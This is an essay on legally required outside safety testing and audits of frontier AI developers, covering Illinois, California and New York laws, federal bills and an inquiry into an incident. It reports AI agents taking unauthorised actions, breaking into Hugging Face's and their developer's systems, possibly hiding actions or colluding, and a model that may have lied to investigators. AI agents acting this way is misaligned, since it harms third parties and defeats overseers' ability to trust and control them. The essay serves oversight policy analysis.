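# Compulsory external safety testing and audits of AI developers

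## What outside testing and auditing of an AI developer consists of

Compulsory external safety testing legally requires companies that build AI systems to let outsiders examine those systems, or the companies' own conduct, for danger. It applies to a small group of firms called frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer medical questions or work through a long task on a computer. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. US laws identify such companies by the amount of computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also exceed a size threshold. Illinois sets that threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

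Outsiders were examining AI models before any law required it. Anyone with an account can send questions to a released model and read its answers, which specialists call black-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessment still relies on public products and public information. Outsiders need the developer's consent to see more.

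### Testing a model and auditing a company

In external testing, people who do not work for a model's developer examine the model's behaviour or abilities. Over four days in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through 122 runs of cybersecurity tasks. An agent is a model that acts by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 actions it had not authorised, across 10 of the runs. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of the models' abilities, so the count is a poor guide to what ordinary customers would encounter.

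Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might present a request for malicious code as a homework exercise, then as a scene in a novel, and keep rewording it until the model complies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the UK's AI minister credits AISI with finding "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies dealt with before release (Narayan, 2026).

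In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what the law or its own published rules require. The company's rules are usually in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. If the framework requires the company to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before every public release, the auditor asks for the records and checks whether the company ran the test on the right model before the release date.

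A safety assessment is an outside judgement on whether a system's risks are acceptable, regardless of the company's own rules. The first Frontier Risk Report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, comes close to one. It considers what harm agents working inside an AI company could intentionally cause, why they might try and whether they would get the chance, none of which depends on what the company has promised.

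A developer can pass a compliance audit and fail a safety assessment. Take the framework with the biological weapons test again, and suppose that it calls for extra safeguards only above a certain score. The company runs the test on time, the model scores just below the mark, and the auditor signs off. If the test was too easy, the model may be dangerous anyway. The danger may also lie somewhere that the framework does not reach, such as the model's use inside the company before anyone has released it. (The mismatch runs the other way too: a firm with a harmless model can fail its audit by filing a document late.)

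In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* that the breach did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An auditor who checked OpenAI against only that provision would have found nothing to report.

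The word "audit" commonly covers both jobs. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. They sensibly want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including models the public never sees. But because the term is so broad, readers learn very little from a headline saying a company "passed an audit" unless they also know what the auditor measured the company against.

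### Who examines models now, and on what terms

Two government institutes do much of the testing that goes beyond public access. The American one was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier ones with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't tell whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to, and a thief or a clever user may get past the safeguards.

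The agreements support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a bad result. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not released it on 10 September. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the institute's independence.

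Britain's AISI, founded in November 2023, works on the same basis. Ministers describe its testing as voluntary collaboration, and eWeek reports that it gets access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The government told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models early, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is harder to establish which developers gave the institute access before any particular release. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google DeepMind had for its Gemini 3. In a second answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested".

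Private evaluators get access to AI developers through contracts. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke, with terms that the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR's evaluations show that cooperative developers may give extensive access but keep some control over what is published. For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought (the working text that a model produces before it answers) and review non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies had approval over non-public evidence. METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was published without some details of a checklist, some longer reasoning extracts and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who works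 at METR, wrote that the redactions changed neither the conclusions nor the tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a publication "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That seems a fair defence of what METR did, but it is also a reason not to treat such a publication as oversight.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of examination by invitation, mostly because the investigators insisted on publishing their terms. After the breach became public, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,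 to investigate the breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. On 26 August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The agreement named seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test they were taking contributed. Six resemble questions that METR had already said such an inquiry should ask, and OpenAI requested the last. The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training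 had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. The inquiry also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so it had no mandate to judge whether the company had been careful.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It gave reasons for them, and the investigators' evidence supports 13 July as the date the agents lost access to Hugging Face. But the window excluded related conduct during training as early as May and an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July, both of which the company had itself disclosed. Nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later.

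The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. On that first visit they worked from about 285 transcripts of agent activity, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. They wrote up their results and listed the gaps. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a much simpler search, which brought the total to roughly 1,300. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. Inviting them back speaks well of OpenAI, and they thank the company for it. But if OpenAI had held to the original two days, the published account would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

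The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. There is a good safety reason to lock away a model that has just taken part in a break-in, and the restriction does not look like an attempt to keep evidence from outsiders in particular. But the team had to infer the model's dispositions from records because they could not observe it in a similar situation.

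The records ran to many millions of words, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the breach, and Wijk and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that it lied to them. Some readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong thought this was disqualifying, and one called it "laughably unacceptable". The investigators reply that nobody could have covered so much material in the time available without such help. I would blame both the contract's timetable and the volume of records, which no contract could have reduced.

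OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the team could publish the scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

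METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting anyone. They write in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. This pressure can arise even when both sides act in good faith, because the developer is free to refuse next time.

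### If the developer could not refuse

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister in September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the breach (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). UK lawmakers had already accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, over a 2024 pledge and the later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*). Companies have since made more promises, including one by six companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits.

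A legal duty would most clearly change which developers are tested. At present, a developer that expects embarrassing results can refuse testing or offer a narrower test, so the public mainly sees results from companies willing to be tested. A duty would also cover developers that would otherwise refuse, which are presumably the ones outsiders would most like to see tested.

It would also mean that the developer no longer drafted the questions. In the Hugging Face case, a regulator with the power to set terms could have asked whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, followed the events past 13 July, demanded a secure way to run the deactivated model, and decided for itself which trade secrets justified a redaction. The investigators would have had less reason to worry about being invited back, because their access would not have depended on an invitation.

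Some of what made the inquiry useful would be harder to obtain by legal compulsion. OpenAI let the team in eight days after disclosing the breach, while its own investigation was still under way. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the team in some depth, and the company provided more data when asked. People who face a penalty tend to answer through lawyers, and an official process could easily have taken longer to begin.

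Much would depend on what the law required the examiner to check. A law that required only a yearly compliance audit would not necessarily have covered any of the seven questions that OpenAI agreed to answer.

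## From a pledge to a legal duty

The consequences of refusing an outside examination depend on how the obligation arose. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise faces criticism, and a public deadline makes the breach easier to see. A statute can add a fine. A government can also bar a developer from offering its model unless it accepts the examination. As of December 2026, six large US companies have made promises with deadlines, and fines for skipping an audit start in Illinois in 2028. In the United States, a general requirement for approval before release exists only in proposals such as the federal MONITOR Act.

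### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal) calls it "morally binding" and says it leaves room for federal legislation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

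The pledge is a moral obligation, so no court would enforce it. A signatory that never hired an auditor would get bad press and might lose some goodwill in Washington. Companies that never signed have no obligation under the pledge. Microsoft, which agreed to government testing in May, is not one of the six signatories.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

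A signatory can therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. According to the White House statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditors are being hired "to monitor model safety". That could mean anything from a full safety assessment to a quarterly phone call. The reported commitments do not include publishing the auditor's name or findings. Still, the dates help a little, because from 1 January any journalist can ask six companies whom they hired, and a refusal to answer would look bad.

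### State laws without an audit

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

The law that California did adopt a year later, SB 53, does not require audits. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), lawmakers who regulate AI early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the basis for them, and government bodies get some power to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design.

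The newer Illinois act uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue as the two earlier laws, but New York's law covers only models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | more than 50 | 100-person threshold | more than 50 |
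| Time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | none | none | from 2028 |

A developer in New York can still take on an enforceable duty to admit outsiders by writing one into its own safety framework. The RAISE Act lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large frontier developer that fails to follow its framework. If a company copied its White House promise about auditors into the framework, it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise. A company that left the promise out would face no such fine, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework short.

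### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

**Who must hire an auditor.** The duty falls on large frontier developers. Later fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the 10^26 computation threshold, so a company can cross it by building on a smaller model. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies. A well-funded start-up with very little revenue is exempt, no matter how large or dangerous its model is.

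The act calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to publish a framework on ten topics and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These requirements cover catastrophic risk from weapons of mass destruction, from cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and from a model escaping control. They do not cover discrimination or harm to a chatbot user's mental health.

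This is a compliance audit, so the auditor need not test a model or judge whether a developer's danger thresholds are sensible. A company whose biological weapons test was too easy could still pass. The developer also largely decides whether to use outside testers. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new model must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. On a plain reading, a company could comply by writing that it rarely uses outside evaluators and that none took part.

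Beyond checking that documents exist, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, which involves some systems that the public never sees.

One apparent oversight is that the audit clause does not expressly cover incident reporting. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section from the audit clause. An auditor would look at the company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, since the framework must include them, but has no express mandate to check whether the company reported every incident to the state within 72 hours. Elsewhere the act describes acceptable federal audits as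 ones that cover incident reporting, so the drafters may have thought their own audit did too.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. No state body approves the auditor.

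The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have built up such standards over decades. For AI, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, says the only generally recognised framework for managing risk is a voluntary one that NIST released in 2023. Unless someone writes better standards before 2028, the first auditors will largely have to choose their own.

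**What the auditor may see.** The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. In return, it may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and demand confidentiality. These security precautions are reasonable for a document on, say, how a model might help with a pathogen, but they could make a large audit very slow. The act names nobody to settle disputes over what is reasonably necessary, and it leaves unclear whether "materials" includes access to run the model.

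The auditor's report contains more than readers usually learn about private evaluations. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements where there are deviations. The report also lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

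**Public and state access.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy and can request access to the report, again "with redactions". The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years.

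The officials who enforce the act ordinarily rely on a report that the company has redacted. Another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. Still, this reliance on redacted reports is the weakest part of the act. Trade secrets justify withholding a passage from competitors far more than from an attorney general, who can legally protect it.

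Under the Illinois act, the state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are substantially equivalent to the act or stricter. To qualify, a federal document must itself require independent audits. A developer may then declare that it will comply with the designated document instead, and breaking that document's rules becomes a breach of the Illinois act. The White House accord does not seem to qualify because it is voluntary.

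### The price of refusing

A large frontier developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The same maximums apply to a company that makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, the company would take in the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, in just under eight minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation in about 23 minutes. If it skipped every audit from 2028 to 2032, and each missed year counted as one violation, it would owe at most $13 million, which is less than two hours of revenue. For a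 company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 17.5 hours of revenue.

An audit could cost more than the first fine. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 worth of model access to examine a single incident, and its investigators were unpaid. A yearly audit of a whole company, by an auditor that charges for its time, could easily cost more than $1 million.

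The incentives get worse if the developer expects the audit to find breaches. Suppose an honest audit would reveal three separate breaches of the company's framework. The attorney general could then seek up to $7 million, with $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each of the others. Refusing the audit would risk a $1 million fine. This calculation is simplified, because an attorney general suing over a missing audit might well find the breaches too. Still, the maximum fine for refusing an audit should surely be higher than the likely fine for what it reveals.

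Illinois also has a filing requirement that is closer to business registration than to licensing. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the act's administrative costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its major owners and three contacts. It need not mention safety, and the act does not require a completed audit before filing. After notice and a hearing, a developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees it owes. The act provides no procedure for shutting down the developer's model.

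Other pressures will have to make companies comply. The state agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, so reporters and customers will know whose audit to look for each year. A company that misrepresents its compliance commits a separate violation. Employees who work on safety incidents can report breaches of the act to the state, and the company may not retaliate. The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but they keep their rights under other laws, and a signed report showing that a company ignored safeguards would help anyone suing for negligence.

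Most large companies obey laws even when they could afford the fines, because their directors don't want to be on record as lawbreakers and their business customers would question them about violations. For the signatories of the White House accord, this pressure probably matters more than a fine would. It would have much less effect on a developer with little reputation to protect.

### New York's verifier bills

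Two matching bills in New York would correct some of these weaknesses. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on 15 May, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed on 29 July and went to the Committee on Science and Technology. Neither seems to have become law by late October, when the Transparency Coalition's list of states that had enacted measures on AI auditors that year included Virginia, Illinois and California, but not New York.

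The bills would require large frontier developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year to check compliance with their own safety frameworks. This is also a compliance audit, but the verifier would have to point out where the framework is too vague to check. It would also judge whether the developer's redactions to its published documents were lawful, and whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and state officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers, and the accreditation regulations would also set how much access verifiers must get. The maximum fines would be the same as in Illinois.

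According to the Transparency Coalition, California and Virginia have started with measures on auditors that do not require developers to hire one. The group says California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for verification organisations, while AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. It says Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law.

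### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City already requires audits of AI in a different field, hiring. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for race and gender bias. The employer must also post the results online and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

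For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers recruited 155 students from a large Cornell University lecture class to look for the results. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, spending at most 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audit reports.

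They found 18 employers with audit reports, about 5% of the sample, and 13 with notices to candidates. Only 11 had both. The rate was hardly better among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit report.

The researchers refuse to conclude that the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two companies using the same software could have different duties if they give its scores different weight. An employer without a posted audit might have no such tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have received an audit and hidden it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term *null compliance*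 for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

The published results were also suspiciously good. For each tool, auditors divided each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A common rule of thumb in US discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below it. Yet in a companion study, people who worked for auditing firms said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

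Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a bad audit result doesn't violate it, but the result can help someone suing under federal discrimination law. The researchers calculate that ignoring the city's law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. They can't prove that employers hid bad audits for this reason, though the evidence is consistent with it. An Illinois developer that expected an auditor to find several breaches would have a similar incentive.

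Illinois has avoided the worst of the scope problem because its law uses computation and revenue to determine which developers it covers, and neither depends on how much weight a manager gives to a score. The law will also apply to only a small number of well-known companies, whose names the state will publish. There may be disputes over borderline cases, because developers often keep their training computation secret, but it will be easy to check whether a company such as OpenAI has posted an audit.

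The enforcement record is more worrying for Illinois. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the department's first two years with the law, published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the bias audits posted by 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

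The department had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it or consult the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Those 32 audits consisted mostly of selection rates and ratios, which are simpler than an account of how a frontier developer tests for biological weapons or guards against a model that evades its oversight. From 2028, an emergency management agency and an attorney general's office in Illinois will have to read reports that cover those subjects but have passages missing.

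## Approved examiners and permission before release

Illinois will let each developer pick its own auditor, and no official has to approve the auditor or the model. A stricter law could limit developers to government-licensed examiners. It could also require government approval before release, as many countries do for new drugs and airliners. A country can adopt either rule without the other. China requires official consent for public AI services but lets the company run the safety assessment itself, while a US bill of July 2026 would license examiners but let the developer decide when to release.

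A hypothetical company the size of OpenAI builds a new model called Heron. The company's safety framework calls for extra safeguards if a model scores above 50 on a test of how well it can help someone make a biological weapon. Heron scores 48, but the test leaves out the hardest laboratory steps, and Heron is very good at those.

From 2028, the auditor in Illinois might arrive months after Heron's release and would find nothing wrong, because the company followed its own rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, a licensed examiner would have to judge whether the test was adequate and tell the government if it wasn't, but the company could release Heron without waiting. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make the company wait for approval before releasing Heron. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government staff working inside the company would test Heron before the company used it, even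 internally.

### Licensed examiners in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. They introduced the shorter bill seven weeks later, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, sorts companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations into three tiers. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

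| Tier | Size over the past 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | a public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | continuing assessment by a licensed examiner |

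Because the thresholds count spending, the bill would cover some well-funded start-ups that Illinois exempts. A company that had raised billions and sold almost nothing would still avoid the audit.

The yearly audit requirement copies much of Illinois's wording, and the audit would only check whether the company followed its own framework. The requirement makes clear, as the Illinois act does not, that the auditor would get access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The fines are also far larger, at up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so a company that skipped its audit for a year could owe $365 million. In Illinois, skipping five yearly audits would cost at most $13 million.

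The very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

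The verification organisation would do a safety assessment, judging whether the company's framework, management and precautions are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the organisation would have access to unredacted material "at any time". The bill's wording is a little weaker, giving it "timely access upon request" to whatever is reasonably necessary. A company could dispute what counts as timely, but the organisation must describe in its report any serious limit on its access.

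### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The organisation would judge whether Heron's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill does not prescribe a calculation, but a simple one shows how the standard works. Suppose Heron is worth $50 billion to its users and adds a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives. At about $13 million a life, the value US transport officials use when they weigh the cost of safety measures, that comes to $130 million, so Heron passes easily.

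Now suppose the examiner estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, or $130 billion, and Heron fails. No test can measure such a small probability with much confidence, so two honest examiners could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. This is defensible as cost-benefit analysis, but it will surprise anyone who expects a safety law to set a maximum level of risk.

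### From a bad report to an emergency order

If the organisation noticed the missing laboratory steps, it would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to say what it had done or would do about the problem, and the organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of the report, the company would send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publish the report with redactions. Officials could read the full version on request. The organisation would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra report at any time, for example after an incident.

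The company would have to respond to the recommendations, but the section on verification does not expressly require it to adopt them. Unless regulations went further, the company could keep selling Heron without adopting them, even while its critics read that the biological weapons test was inadequate.

If the organisation decided Heron posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully breaking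 one would be a crime.

The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which allows very different readings. Because a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, an aggressive Secretary could call almost any dangerous model a present risk, while a timid examiner could wait for signs of an actual plot before referring anything. Heron is dangerous in the wrong hands but has not yet fallen into them, so it could count as an imminent risk under the first reading but not the second.

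The verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the weakness and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. Injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct, so losing its licence is its main risk. This should encourage it to record every doubt.

Very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verification organisation, counted from the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients. An Under Secretary who disliked the scheme could therefore prevent it from starting by not licensing any organisations.

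### State laws and the November revision

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July bill narrowed this to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI. But Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, so the bill would have displaced the only yearly audit requirement any state had enacted for frontier developers.

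On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The most important change is that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The MONITOR and SAFE bills also leave stronger state laws in place. The update still relies on independent verification organisations and would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

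### Government consent and government testers

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service carried the announcement). Under the Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, independent verification organisations would evaluate advanced models, and developers would need approval before releasing them.

Such a rule mainly changes what happens when officials do nothing. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Heron stays on the market unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against it, while under MONITOR it stays off the market until somebody approves it. An understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through under FRONTIER and hold up harmless ones under MONITOR. The choice between the bills depends partly on which mistake is worse and partly on how competent one expects the regulator to be.

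Requiring approval before *release* would also not have covered the best-known incident of 2026, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing at OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closer to covering such cases because government evaluators would test models before internal use too. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

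Beyond testing, the draft would let the Commerce Department's testing institute require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. The institute could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

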